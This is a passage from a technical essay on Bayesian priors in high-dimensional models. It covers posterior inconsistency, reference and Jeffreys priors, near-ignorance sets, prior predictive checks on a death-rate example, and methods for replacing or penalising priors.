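Schwartz's first condition alone ensures that the posterior gets the probabilities of intervals right, but not the density itself. Barron showed this in 1988 with a counterexample in which the true density is uniform between 0 and 1. Half the prior probability goes to a smooth family that includes the uniform density, but with very little probability close to it. The other half goes to oscillating densities. For each whole number N, the prior divides the range into 2N² equal intervals and includes every density that equals 2 on half of them and 0 on the other half.

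A finely oscillating density has a chance of only about 2⁻ⁿ of being positive at all n data points, but when it is, its likelihood is 2ⁿ times that of the truth. As a group, the oscillating densities therefore predict the data as well as the truth does. Apart from constants, their total likelihood, weighted by the prior and divided by the likelihood of the truth, is at least 1/n. The same total for the smooth family is at most e^(−2√n) at infinitely many sample sizes. With n = 100, these bounds are 0.01 and 2 × 10⁻⁹. So the posterior repeatedly concentrates on densities that are zero on half the range, even as the data grow without limit.

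Bariletto and Walker (2025), in *On A Necessary Condition For Posterior Inconsistency*, examine how this can happen in models that satisfy Schwartz's first condition and whose posterior keeps the likelihood ratio per observation below some bound. If the estimated density is inconsistent, the posterior must repeatedly put mass on densities that fit the data better than the truth by a factor of about e^(γn), for some γ > 0. The prior probability of those densities must then be close to e^(−γn), so that the two factors cancel. In Barron's example, γ is ln 2. Bariletto and Walker argue that nobody could choose a prior with this match without knowing the truth, and conclude that this kind of inconsistency is no practical concern. In support, they show that Barron's prior is consistent at every density in the model except the uniform one.

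The theorem is strong evidence that density estimates rarely fail in this way, but the claim that building such a prior requires knowing the truth is too strong. Bariletto and Walker describe Barron's counterexample as the only one known. The fair-coin regression seems to work in the same way, although it concerns a regression function. Model 0 gives positive probability to coins that are nearly fair, the saturated model's predictions average out to exactly the truth, and its typical posterior draw fits the data about 1.2 times better per patient than the truth does. Nobody needed to know the truth to build that prior, because flat priors on probabilities are a common default and a fair coin is an ordinary hypothesis. Still, the failure occurs at a single truth, and faster-falling weights prevent it. The theorem also does not cover models without such a bound, and Bariletto and Walker leave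 nonparametric mixtures, for example, to future work.

### Priors that exclude each other

Doob's theorem gives each analyst a guarantee that holds only under her own prior, which is why Ritov considers it weak when there are many unknowns. Even similar priors can become easy to tell apart as the number of unknowns grows. In his example, two priors treat the pixels of a picture as independent normals with standard deviation 1, but one has mean 0 and the other 0.002. Suppose a coin toss decides which prior a picture is drawn from, and an observer who sees every pixel exactly has to guess which it was. The best possible rule errs 31% of the time for a 500 × 500 picture, but only about 3 times in 10 million for a 5,000 × 5,000 picture. A small difference in spread matters even more, and with standard deviations of 1 and 1.01 the error rate is about 0.02% at 500 × 500.

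With infinitely many pixels, the two priors put all their probability on sets of pictures that don't overlap. With probability one, the average pixel is exactly 0 under one prior and exactly 0.002 under the other. Each analyst is certain that her posterior will be consistent, but Doob's theorem guarantees this only for a set of pictures that has probability zero under the other analyst's prior.

Mutually exclusive priors can still lead to the same conclusions. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that two Bayesians who agree on which events are possible will come to agree about future observations. Mutually exclusive priors don't meet that condition, and Diaconis and Freedman point out that Dirichlet priors usually don't either. They prove that in suitably regular models, a prior is consistent at every truth exactly when an analyst with any other prior is sure that the forecasts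 from the two priors will converge, in a weaker sense than Blackwell and Dubins's. They argue that this gives subjective Bayesians, who don't believe in a true parameter, a reason to care about consistency.

The pixel priors exclude each other only because each puts nearly all its probability on a narrow range of values for the average pixel. If both analysts treat the common mean as unknown, and give it normal priors with standard deviation 1 centred on 0 and 0.002, their joint priors become almost identical. The best rule for telling them apart is then wrong more than 49.9% of the time, however large the picture is. But if the analysts fix the pixel standard deviation at 1 and 1.01, their priors still exclude each other, and each analyst needs another hyperparameter, for the standard deviation, to avoid this.

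## Can a prior be vague about everything at once?

No prior can be vague about everything at once. An analyst can usually make a prior vague about a few quantities chosen in advance, but it will still put nearly all its probability on a narrow range of values for others. The two analysts with the pixel priors needed one hyperparameter for the mean and another for the standard deviation, and they might have needed a third for the next quantity they considered.

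### Flat for one quantity, uneven for another

The conflict appears with a single unknown. The ecologist gave θ, the share of plots that a bird occupies, a flat prior between 0 and 1. Let φ = θ² be the chance that the bird occupies both of two plots picked at random. The density of φ is the density of θ times a factor for how much the change of variable stretches or squeezes the scale:

π(φ) = π(θ) × |dθ/dφ| = 1/(2√φ).

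Her prior therefore puts half its probability on values of φ below 1/4, whereas a flat prior on φ would put only a quarter there. If knowing nothing about θ justifies a flat prior on θ, then knowing nothing about φ should justify a flat prior on φ, but the two priors can't both be flat. Only linear changes of variable, such as from metres to feet, keep a flat prior flat.

Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2015) write in *Overall Objective Priors* that this was the main criticism of Pierre-Simon Laplace, who recommended constant priors in 1812 and whose approach dominated statistics for over a century. They consider very wide proper priors more dangerous than flat ones. When a flat prior leads to an improper posterior, the simulation usually fails to converge, which warns the analyst. In the same case, a wide proper prior still gives a proper posterior, but the answer depends on the arbitrary width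 the analyst chose.

Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule in 1946 that gives consistent answers under any change of variable. It makes the prior density proportional to √I(θ), where the Fisher information I(θ) measures how sharply the data distinguish θ from nearby values. Because I(φ) = I(θ) × (dθ/dφ)², changing the variable from θ to φ multiplies √I by |dθ/dφ|, the same factor by which a density is multiplied. For the ecologist, the rule gives θ a density proportional to 1/√(θ(1 − θ)), whether she applies it to θ directly or applies it to φ and converts the result back to θ.

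Jeffreys's rule works well for one unknown but badly for many. Suppose the neuroscientist makes three recordings and sees one of the 1,000 possible firing patterns twice and another once. The rule adds half a recording to each pattern's count, so the two patterns she saw get a combined probability of 4/503, or 0.8%. For the 1,000 compounds, the rule gives a flat prior on every effect, which leads to overestimating the sum of the squared effects, as in Stein's example. Berger and colleagues know of no model with several unknowns for which they would recommend the rule.

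### Reference priors

José Bernardo introduced reference priors in 1979 to deal with several unknowns. The analyst chooses a quantity of interest, then looks for the prior under which she would, on average, learn the most about it from the data. With one unknown and a smooth model, this gives Jeffreys's prior. With several unknowns, the prior can depend on which quantity she chose, as the table shows.

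| Model | Quantity of interest | Reference prior, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Normal data, unknown mean μ and standard deviation σ | μ or σ | 1/σ |
| The same | μ/σ | 1/(σ√(2σ² + μ²)) |
| m normal means, each measured with variance 1 | any one mean | constant |
| The same | length ‖μ‖ of the list of means | 1/‖μ‖^(m−1) |

In the first model the disagreement is mild. For a given σ, the prior for μ/σ has about a seventh as much density at a ratio of 10 as at zero, while the prior for μ or σ has the same density at every ratio. Berger and colleagues compared the resulting posteriors for μ/σ and found them close with only two observations and visually indistinguishable with more than four.

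With 1,000 means, doubling all of them leaves the first prior's density unchanged but divides the second's by 2⁹⁹⁹. This decrease cancels the growth of volume with distance from zero, so the second prior is flat on the length of the vector of means.

This second prior is equivalent to giving the means independent normal priors with mean 0 and a shared standard deviation, which has its own flat prior. Berger and colleagues think it works well for each mean and for the length. But like the unknown variance that the pharmacologist's colleague tried, it gets the sum of squares right and the average effect wrong. So a prior can be acceptable for 1,001 quantities and still fail for another that the pharmacologist would obviously want.

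As a compromise, Berger and colleagues also searched for the Dirichlet parameter β whose posteriors for a probability table with m entries came closest, on average, to the reference posteriors for all the individual entries. The best value was about 0.8/m, and they recommend 1/m for simplicity. With 1/m, the neuroscientist's three recordings would give the two observed patterns probabilities of about 1/2 and 1/4, which is sensible. But fixing β still builds in a belief about the entropy. If a cell uses ten patterns equally often, its entropy is three standard deviations from the prior mean.

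Their other proposal treats β as unknown and gives it a reference prior, which depends on the planned number of recordings. By their approximate formula, the median β corresponds to an expected entropy of 2.8 bits if she plans 10 recordings and 5.8 bits if she plans 100. Her plans don't affect how the cell behaves, so this prior can't describe her beliefs about the cell.

Rousseau (2015), in *Comment on Article by Berger, Bernardo, and Sun*, finds it disturbing to change the prior whenever the question changes, and argues that the problem grows with the size of the model. In smooth models with few unknowns, the prior has only a second-order effect on the posterior in large samples, but in infinite-dimensional models its influence never entirely disappears. A prior in such a model can work well for estimating a whole density and still work badly for particular quantities computed from it,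 so it may be too much to expect one prior to suit every question.

Berger, Bernardo and Sun largely agree in their *Rejoinder* (2015). They expect that no objective prior is optimal for every quantity of interest, and that the most anyone can hope for is one that is reasonable for all of them. Even that may be impossible in nonparametric problems, because it can be hard to find a satisfactory prior for even a single quantity.

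### A theorem about weighted sums of squares

Ritov and colleagues prove a theorem that makes this concern precise. Their model has a long list of unknowns β₁, β₂, …, and the analyst measures each one with noise of variance 1/n. She knows that βᵢ lies between −i^(−α) and i^(−α), so the range narrows along the list. The theorem requires her prior to leave each βᵢ uncertain even if she knows all the others, by giving at least some fixed probability η to each of four equal parts of the possible range of βᵢ².

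For almost every truth under such a prior, there are weights g₁, g₂, … for which the posterior mean of g₁β₁² + g₂β₂² + … is not √n-consistent, meaning its error shrinks more slowly than 1/√n. "Almost every" means a set of truths whose prior probability approaches one as n grows. When α is between 3/4 and 1, the simple unbiased estimate, which subtracts the noise variance from each squared measurement, reaches the 1/√n rate.

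The proof relies on the unknowns far down the list, whose ranges are narrower than the noise. A single measurement gives almost no information about such an unknown, so the posterior estimate of its square comes mostly from the prior and the other data. Some of these estimates are too low and some are too high. The proof gives weight 1 to squares whose estimates are wrong in one direction and weight 0 to the rest, so the errors add up instead of cancelling.

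A finite example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a geneticist measures the effects of ten million variants once each, with noise variance 1. The true effects are spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, and her prior matches that distribution exactly. She wants to estimate the sum of squared effects for a group of 4.2 million of these variants.

| How the group relates to the effects | True sum | Posterior mean | Typical error of the unbiased estimate |
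|---|---|---|---|
| No relation | about 14,100 | 14,100 | 2,900 |
| Exactly the variants with above-average squares | 26,900 | 14,100 | 2,900 |

Her posterior standard deviation is about 6 in both cases. If the group has no relation to the effects, her estimate is far better than the unbiased one. It becomes worse once the group's squared effects are about 20% above the average for all variants. That relation is much weaker than in the second row, and it could easily arise if the group consists of variants in genes active in a diseased organ.

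The theorem shows only that the error shrinks too slowly. With α = 0.8, the bias in the proof falls roughly as n^(−0.375), so its ratio to 1/√n doubles only when n grows 256-fold. The theorem also doesn't rule out a good prior for weights that the analyst knows beforehand, because the troublesome weights depend on the truth.

Ritov and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, for any given measure of error, some prior achieves a worst-case error arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. The measure can combine two goals, such as estimating the whole list and estimating one sum. But the prior may depend on the goals and the sample size, so a new question may require a different prior.

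### What a shared hyperparameter leaves fixed

The usual remedy for a concentrated prior is a shared hyperparameter. If it sets the common mean, it restores uncertainty about the overall average, and if it sets the common variance, it restores uncertainty about the overall scale. The theorem still applies, because it allows the unknowns to depend on one another as long as none is nearly determined by the rest.

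Differences between groups stay concentrated, as Ritov found for exchangeable unknowns in general. If each unknown has variance σ² and each pair has covariance c, then for two separate groups of a and b unknowns,

Var(difference between the group averages) = (σ² − c)(1/a + 1/b).

For a given σ², a shared hyperparameter raises c, which makes the difference even smaller.

There are more than 10²⁹⁹ ways to divide the ecologist's 1,000 species into two equal groups, and for each division her prior makes it nearly certain that the two groups have similar average occupancies. If occupancies vary much, the prior is wrong about some of these divisions. For example, if occupancies are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the 500 most widespread species average 0.75 and the others 0.25. She can give forest and grassland species separate means, but only if she has thought that habitat might matter.

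Being vague about the scale of the unknowns also leaves the shape of their distribution nearly fixed when there are many of them. Ritov and colleagues give k unknowns independent normal priors with mean 0 and a shared standard deviation, which itself has an exponential prior. They measure shape by the kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the square of the average squared deviation. Rescaling all the unknowns doesn't change this ratio, so uncertainty about the scale can't widen its prior. For a large normal sample, the ratio is close to 3. In their simulations, the prior probability of a ratio below 2.5 was 0.82 for 5 unknowns, 0.27 for 50, 0.0025 for 500 and negligible for 5,000.

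Ordinary collections can have ratios below 2.5. One spread evenly between two limits has a ratio of 1.8, and one split equally between two values has a ratio of 1. In Senn's drug example, an unknown variance leaves open what share of drugs have effects above 4 mmHg. But if that share turns out to be 16%, the fixed normal shape implies that about 2.3% of drugs exceed 8 mmHg, however many drugs there are.

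An analyst can avoid fixing the shape of the unknowns' distribution by putting a prior on the whole distribution, such as a Dirichlet process. But this nonparametric prior also encodes strong beliefs, such as the surveyor's certainty that measurements would repeat. Berger and colleagues warn in their rejoinder that standard objective priors can be terrible at higher levels of a model.

### Using a set of priors

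If no single prior can express ignorance, an analyst could use many at once and report the range of their answers. The statistician Peter Walley developed this approach in a 1991 book. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) describes two principles behind it. The symmetry principle requires an ignorant person to treat all outcomes alike. The embedding principle requires that the probability of an event not depend on how finely she divides the alternatives. A flat prior violates the embedding principle because it gives "present" a probability of 1/2 against "absent", but 2/3 if she splits "present" into "breeding" and "not breeding".

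Walley proved that only one model satisfies both principles, and in that model the probability of every uncertain event can be anything from 0 to 1. But someone who starts with every possible prior never learns from data. For almost any value of the unknown, the set of priors includes one that assigns probability 1 to that value, and data that are possible under that value leave that prior unchanged.

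His alternative, near-ignorance, uses a smaller set. For the ecologist it could contain every beta prior with a fixed strength s and any mean between 0 and 1. Before she visits any plots, the probability of finding the bird on the next one ranges from 0 to 1. After she finds it on m of n plots, the range is

m/(s + n) to (m + s)/(s + n).

With s = 2, seven birds in ten plots give a range from 0.58 to 0.75, and 700 in 1,000 plots give a range from 0.699 to 0.701. In each case, every prior in the set gives an answer within the range.

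Benavoli, Mangili and colleagues (2014), in *Imprecise Dirichlet process with application to the hypothesis test on the probability that X ≤ Y*, extend the idea to whole distributions. Their set of priors contains every Dirichlet process with a given strength s, whatever its base distribution. They prove that before any data are observed, the expected value of any bounded function of an observation can lie anywhere in that function's range. The set comes closer than any single prior to being vague about everything.

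However, the set is vague only where its priors differ. Under every Dirichlet process in it, values tend to repeat. With s = 2, each gives the second measurement at least a one-in-three chance of equalling the first, and none gives a probability above about 10⁻¹³⁰ that 100 measurements all differ. The surveyor's hidden certainty therefore remains, and all the priors share it. Piatti and colleagues likewise note that near-ignorance leaves only some functions of the unknowns completely open.

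### Ranges that are too wide

A set of priors can also give a range of estimates too wide to be useful. Suppose the pharmacologist's colleague, who measured 1,000 compounds once each, uses the set of all normal priors with variance 1 and a common mean between −5 and 5. His measurements average 1. Each prior moves the estimate halfway towards its own mean, so his estimates of the average effect range from −2 to 3, although the plain average has a standard error of only 0.03. The range stays wide because he updates each prior separately and keeps them all, even though the data contradict most of them. Treating the common mean as a hyperparameter would weight the priors by how well they predicted the data and put the estimate near 1.

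In other cases, learning stops altogether. Piatti and colleagues estimate what share of a population is ill, using a medical test with known error rates. One positive result would rule out a share of zero if the test never erred, but if it can err at all, every result is possible whatever the share. However many results are positive, the near-ignorance set includes priors so concentrated near zero that the positives are probably all errors. It also includes priors equally concentrated near one. The probability that the next person is ill therefore still ranges from 0 to 1 after a million tests, even if the error rate is one in a billion. With a single flat prior, an error rate that small would make almost no difference.

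Piatti and colleagues argue that the problem is general because nearly all real observations involve some error. They suggest using beliefs that are weak but stronger than near-ignorance, even if that means giving up symmetry or embedding.

Marco Zaffalon, who co-wrote that criticism, also defended near-ignorance in the 2014 paper on the imprecise Dirichlet process, written with Benavoli and colleagues. They treat an undecided result as useful information. They use their set of priors to test whether one medical treatment is better than another, and the test is undecided when the best decision depends on the prior. They found that the standard rank test still produced a decision in these cases, but that it was virtually random. With 20 observations, up to almost 20% of cases were undecided. A researcher who gets an undecided result can collect more data, which reduces the share of undecided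 cases.

This is a good defence for a comparison based on direct observations, where more data narrow the range. It doesn't answer the objection about imperfect tests, because the range doesn't narrow with more data in that case.

*A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) describes a compromise for engineers, who usually know something about failure rates. It gives up the claim to start from ignorance so that the results can show when the data conflict with prior assumptions. The set of priors is limited to those whose mean and strength lie within stated ranges. Suppose an engineer thinks that a failure probability is between 0.1 and 0.3, and allows strengths from 1 to 10. If she sees two failures in ten trials, her estimates range from 0.15 to 0.25. If she sees eight, they range from 0.45 to 0.75, and the wider range shows that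 the data conflict with what she assumed.

### If vagueness was never the aim

Subjective Bayesians reject the goal that reference priors and near-ignorance share. Dennis Lindley, as Ritov summarises him, held that people should express all uncertainty as probability, and that a prior describes what a particular person believes before seeing the data. Her prior should be as informative as her knowledge, so it doesn't have to be vague about everything. It also can't depend on which quantity she wants to estimate, because asking a different question doesn't change what she believes.

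On this view, the theorem about weighted sums is not a paradox. If the geneticist thinks that which variants are in a group is unrelated to the size of their effects, she should expect her errors to cancel. If she suspects a relation, she should include it in the prior. Ritov and colleagues acknowledge that such a Bayesian sees no logical contradiction in these failures, because she considered the combinations of truth and question that cause them very improbable from the start.

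The position is coherent, but it is hard to write down a joint prior that anyone really holds. The ecologist can reject what her prior implies about the average occupancy only after someone has shown it to her, and she cannot be shown what it implies for most of the 10²⁹⁹ ways of dividing her species. In practice, a subjective prior for a large model can express her beliefs about the quantities she has examined, while convenient assumptions such as independence or exchangeability determine the rest.

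## How can hidden beliefs be found and replaced?

In a few seconds, the ecologist could have found her belief about the average occupancy of 1,000 species by drawing 1,000 occupancies from her prior, averaging them, and repeating this a few times. The general procedure has five steps.

1. List the derived quantities that matter. Averages, differences between groups, correlations, products and extreme values are good candidates, because vague priors often constrain them.
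2. Draw a complete set of unknowns from the joint prior.
3. Compute every listed quantity from that draw, and repeat steps 2 and 3 about a thousand times.
4. Ask people who know the subject which values would astonish them, preferably before they see the draws, and compare their answers with the spread of the draws.
5. Repeat the whole procedure whenever the model gains unknowns.

In a prior predictive check, the analyst draws the unknowns from the prior, simulates data from the likelihood given each draw, and judges whether the simulated data look plausible. This helps when experts have opinions about outcomes but not about regression coefficients or network weights.

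### A prior on death rates

In 1996, Gelman, Meng and Stern estimated the yearly death rate at each age from 35 to 64 for people insured under a certain policy. They assumed that the rate increases with age and that the curve is convex, so the increase from one age to the next never gets smaller. Partly for simplicity, they used a uniform prior, which gave the same density to every increasing, convex list of 30 rates between 0 and 1.

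Let θ₃₀ be the death rate at age 64. Halving all the rates in an allowed list produces another allowed list, in which θ₃₀ is below 0.5. Every allowed list with θ₃₀ below 0.5 comes from exactly one other list in this way. Since halving 30 coordinates divides the volume by 2³⁰,

P(θ₃₀ < 0.5) = 0.5³⁰ ≈ 9 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Under the prior, it is therefore almost certain that more than half of the 64-year-olds die within the year. The same argument gives P(θ₃₀ < c) = c³⁰ for any c between 0 and 1, so the median of θ₃₀ is 98%.

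*Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values* (Hjort, Dahl and Steinbakk, 2005) uses this prior as an example of one that is mathematically proper but unreasonable. The paper prints the inequality the wrong way round, giving θ₃₀ > 0.5 a probability below 10⁻⁹, but correctly concludes that very few people would live to 60 under this prior.

The checking procedure confirms this. Every allowed curve is the sum of a constant, a straight rise and 28 later upward bends. The contributions of these 30 pieces to θ₃₀, plus the gap between θ₃₀ and 1, are 31 shares that add up to 1. These shares have a flat prior, like the neuroscientist's table of firing patterns. The gap is just one of the 31 shares, so θ₃₀ is nearly always close to 1. The accompanying table compares the average rates under the prior with the recorded rates.

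| Age | Average death rate under the prior | Recorded death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 3% | 0.2% |
| 50 | 20% | 0.3% |
| 60 | 60% | 1.3% |
| 64 | 97% | 1.7% |

At the prior's average rates, about 4 in 1,000 people aged 35 would reach 60. At the recorded rates, about 890 would.

The prior probability of a rate at age 64 as low as the recorded one is about 10⁻⁵³, but the data corrected most of the error. The 30 rates together predict a total number of deaths, T, for the insured group. Multiplying all the rates by a constant multiplies T by the same constant, so the flat prior gives T a density proportional to T²⁹. There were 224 deaths, and the posterior for T has a mean of 254 and a standard deviation of 16. The prior acts like 30 extra deaths, one for each unknown rate, and makes the estimated overall death rate about 13% too high. For an insurer with a tenth as many customers and 22 deaths,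 the posterior mean would be 52.

A tiny prior probability therefore doesn't prove that a prior is dogmatic. Here the density is constant near the truth, and there are only 30 unknowns compared with 224 deaths. The check reveals a strange belief, but the analyst needs a further calculation or a trial fit to simulated data to learn how much that belief will distort her results.

### How many draws are enough?

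If an event has prior probability p, the share of S independent draws in which it occurs has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/S).

With 1,000 draws and p = 5%, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points, which is small enough to compare the estimate with an expert's rough opinion. A thousand draws would have revealed the hidden belief in the death-rate prior, since the lowest value of θ₃₀ among them would typically be about 0.79.

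The probabilities of rare outcomes are harder to estimate by simulation. If an event never occurs in 1,000 draws, the analyst can be 95% confident only that its probability is below about 0.3%. Estimating a probability p to within 10% of its value takes roughly 100/p draws, or 100 billion for a one-in-a-billion event. This matters if she wants to know whether realistic data could overturn the prior, because probabilities of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁴⁰ both look like zero in a small simulation.

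She can estimate the probability of a rare event by splitting it into stages. Under the death-rate prior, 10% of the lists have θ₃₀ below 0.926. Among those, 10% have θ₃₀ below 0.858, and nine such stages reach 0.5. With 10,000 independent draws at each stage, or 90,000 in total, the product of the nine estimated shares has a relative error of about 9%. Sampling within each stage is easy for this prior because she can rescale earlier draws. In most models she would need an algorithm that produces correlated draws, which makes the error larger and harder to judge.

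More draws don't help with a quantity that nobody listed, so a clean result applies only to the quantities that the analyst examined.

### Repeating the check as a model grows

A prior that works in a small model can fail in a larger version of it. Gelman (1996), in *Bayesian Model-Building by Pure Thought*, shows that under a uniform prior, the estimate of an increasing series depends on how finely the analyst divides time. Chudzicki (2013), in *A Bayesian Model for a Function Increasing by Chi-Squared Jumps (in Stan)*, explains the example. A curve rises from 0 to 1 over N equal steps, and every increasing list of values in between has the same density. The values in between behave like N − 1 independent uniform draws sorted from lowest to highest, so the value at the halfway point has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1/(2√(N + 1)). The standard deviation is 0.15 for 10 steps, 0.05 for 100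 and 0.016 for 1,000, so on a fine grid nearly all the allowed curves are almost straight lines.

Chudzicki replaces the uniform prior with independent upward jumps, each drawn from a chi-squared distribution with k₀/N degrees of freedom and then rescaled. The sum of N such jumps is chi-squared with k₀ degrees of freedom for any N, so the prior on the curve's shape stays the same as the grid gets finer. The height at the halfway point, as a share of the final height, has a standard deviation of 0.20 if k₀ is 10 and 0.10 if k₀ is 50. The uniform prior corresponds to k₀ = 2N, so it becomes more rigid with every added point.

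The new prior also contains a hidden belief, which Chudzicki noticed only partway through the project. As the grid gets finer, the curve approaches one that rises only in sudden jumps, which would be wrong for many quantities. In a test with 50 simulated observations, the data provided little information about k₀, so the prior on k₀ still largely determined how straight the fitted curves were.

### The prior that the software uses

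Step 2 of the procedure requires draws from the prior that the software applies, which can differ from the one the analyst typed in. *Opaque Prior Distributions in Bayesian Latent Variable Models* (Merkle, Ariyo and colleagues, 2023) describes several ways this happens in models that explain survey answers or test scores by unobserved traits.

A table of correlations is valid only if no weighted sum of the variables would have a negative variance, a condition called positive definiteness. Merkle and colleagues give each of the six unknown correlations in a model of political democracy a uniform prior between −1 and 1. They drew 100,000 tables from these priors, and 57,818 were invalid. The program JAGS stops at an invalid table, whereas Stan rejects it and continues. Stan's effective prior is therefore the stated one restricted to valid tables, which favours correlations near zero.

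The restriction becomes much stronger in larger tables. If all the correlations among d variables are unknown, and every valid table has the same prior density, each correlation has a prior standard deviation of 1/√(d + 1). For 100 variables, this gives any particular correlation a 95% prior probability of lying between about −0.19 and 0.19. Merkle and colleagues recommend a single prior for the whole table, such as the LKJ distribution, when the model doesn't constrain the table. This guarantees valid tables, but the LKJ distribution's uniform setting gives exactly the same narrow priors on individual correlations.

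Ordered unknowns cause another discrepancy. A survey question with four ordered answers needs three thresholds that divide an underlying scale into four categories. If the analyst gives each threshold a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 5, a program could draw three values and sort them. The package blavaan instead applies the stated prior to the lowest threshold and to the logarithms of the gaps between thresholds. The probability that the lowest two thresholds are less than 0.1 apart is about 2% with sorting and 32% with blavaan's method. If people's positions on the scale are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a gap that narrow means fewer than 4% of people would choose the second answer.

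Merkle and colleagues note that posterior summaries can be accurate despite these differences, but prior predictive checks and Bayes factors are wrong if an analyst computes them from the stated prior. In the democracy model, the Bayes factor for including two of the correlations was about 106 with the stated prior and 255 with the effective one. The safest way to draw from the effective prior is to run the same program with the same constraints but without the likelihood.

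### Comparing the prior with the data

Data can expose a hidden belief. For example, the geneticist with a million variants would have found hers by comparing the sum of her squared measurements with the sum her prior predicted.

A more common check simulates new data from the fitted model instead of the prior. The posterior predictive p-value is the probability that the simulated data deviate from the model at least as much as the real data do. Hjort and colleagues show that this check can miss a conflict with the prior. In their simplest example, where the check compares the sample average with the unknown mean, the p-value approaches 1/2 as the sample grows, whatever the average is.

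The p-value can be corrected by drawing many data sets from the prior and the likelihood, computing the p-value for each, and finding the share that are at least as low as the real one. One test of this method used records of European dippers, birds that researchers marked and recaptured over several years. One model had separate survival and capture probabilities for each year, 12 unknowns in all, and the other had one probability of each kind. All the unknowns had independent uniform priors. The original p-values were 0.075 for the large model and 0.060 for the small one, so the large model seemed to fit slightly better. After the correction they were 0.002 and 0.022, which reversed the order. The 0.002 is imprecise because it comes from a single simulated data set out of 500. A low p-value also doesn't show whether the prior or the likelihood is at fault.

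This method needs a prior that produces sensible data, which rules out the death-rate prior. Hjort and colleagues suggest keeping the vague prior to fit the model, so that the data can guide the estimates, and using a narrower prior for the simulations, for example with θ₃₀ between 3% and 7%. But the vague prior still influences the fit, because it adds 30 deaths. The narrower prior would need checking too, because the recorded rate at age 64 was 1.7%, well below their example range.

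### Replacing the prior on one quantity

Once a check has exposed an unwanted belief, the analyst may want to change it and leave the rest of the prior alone. Kessler, Hoff and Dunson (2018), in *Marginally Specified Priors for Nonparametric Bayesian Estimation*, give a general way to do this. Let π₀(θ) be the original joint prior, g = g(θ) the derived quantity, p₀(g) its induced prior and p₁(g) the prior that the analyst wants for it. The original prior factors into p₀(g) and the conditional distribution of θ given g. Replacing the first factor gives

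π₁(θ) = π₀(θ) × p₁(g(θ)) / p₀(g(θ)).

The new prior raises the density of every θ whose value of g was too improbable and lowers the density of the others. It can't give probability to values of g that were impossible under the original prior.

Among all joint priors with the wanted distribution for g, this one is closest to the original. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence K, which splits into two parts:

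K(π₁, π₀) = K(p₁, p₀) + average over g of K(π₁(θ | g), π₀(θ | g)),

where the average uses the new prior p₁. The choice of p₁ fixes the first part. The second part is never negative, and it is zero only if the conditional distribution of θ given g stays the same. (Kessler and colleagues print the formula with averages over the original prior, but the argument needs the new one.)

The method requires only a small change to the usual fitting software. A Metropolis–Hastings algorithm explores the posterior by proposing a move from θ to a new value θ* and accepting it with probability r₀, or 1 if r₀ is larger than 1. Since the likelihood is the same under both priors, the new ratio is

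r₁ = r₀ × [p₁(g*)/p₀(g*)] / [p₁(g)/p₀(g)],

where g* is the derived quantity at θ*.

For the death rates, p₀ is exactly 30θ₃₀²⁹. To make θ₃₀ uniform between 0 and 1, the analyst divides the original prior by θ₃₀²⁹. This removes 29 of the 30 extra deaths and lowers the posterior mean for T from 254 to 225. *Reference priors for constrained rate models of count data*, by Sonksen and Peruggia, considers another way of freeing the overall level, which is to treat the upper limit on the death rates as random.

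### How well the replacement worked

Kessler and colleagues first tested their method on the lengths of eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser and the waiting times between them. They treated 272 records as the whole population and used 30 of them as data. They kept only the means and variances of another 30, as prior information. The records form two clusters, and the 30 used as data happened to include too many from one cluster.

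They compared three versions of a Dirichlet process mixture, the model that sorted birds into groups. Setting the standard prior to match the known means and variances forced the groups close together, and the fitted distribution missed the two clusters. A vague prior found both clusters but reproduced the imbalance in the sample. The third version kept the vague prior but replaced its distribution for the means and variances. It found both clusters and came closest to the population. The comparison used a single random split of one data set.

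The second test used a table of 1,152 probabilities, one for each combination of sex, citizenship, language, type of employer and means of travel to work. A flat prior on this table makes an analyst 95% sure that between 6.7% and 9.9% of people travel by car, truck or van. The range is centered near one-twelfth because this is one of 12 travel categories. The true share among 40,769 survey participants was 92%.

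Kessler and colleagues simulated 200 data sets at each of six sizes, from 100 to 40,000 people. An ordinary Dirichlet prior with the right shares for each variable estimated those shares well, but estimated the relationships between variables worse than the alternatives at every size. A vaguer Dirichlet prior did better on the relationships but worse on the shares. Their replacement prior did about as well as the better of the two on each. Its prior information was centred on the true shares, so the experiment shows what the method can do with accurate knowledge but doesn't test it with wrong knowledge.

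### What replacing one belief leaves in place

Replacing the prior on g leaves the conditional distribution of θ given g unchanged, along with all the other beliefs it implies. Suppose the ecologist replaces her prior on average occupancy with a uniform one. If the average turns out to be 0.7, she will be nearly certain that about 79% of her species occupy more than half the plots, because her original prior still determines how 1,000 occupancies with that average are distributed.

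Computing p₀ can be difficult too. Kessler and colleagues suggest estimating it from draws of the original prior, which works when that prior is widely spread over the values of interest. The ecologist's original prior is so concentrated that no draw will ever have an average above 0.7, so she can't use draws to estimate how much to raise the density there. She would need a formula or staged sampling. Computing p₀ is harder still for several quantities at once. In the survey example, the researchers approximated it by treating the five variables' shares as independent.

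### Penalising complexity

Another approach is to build a better prior from the start. In *Penalising Model Component Complexity* (2017), Simpson, Rue and colleagues begin with a base model, the simplest version of a component, and use a flexibility parameter to measure how far the component departs from it. For example, an epidemiologist might give each region its own effect on the logarithm of disease risk, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Here σ is the flexibility parameter, and the base model has σ = 0, so all regions are alike.

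A penalised-complexity prior measures the distance from the base model as √(2K), where K is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and makes the density fall exponentially with that distance. For the regional effects, the distance is proportional to σ, so σ has an exponential prior with some rate λ. The user sets λ by naming a value U that σ is unlikely to exceed and the probability α of exceeding it:

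P(σ > U) = e^(−λU) = α, so λ = −ln(α)/U.

If the epidemiologist gives σ a 1% chance of exceeding 1, then λ is 4.6 and the median of σ is 0.15. Because the distance compares distributions, she gets the same prior whether she describes the component by its standard deviation, its variance or the inverse of its variance.

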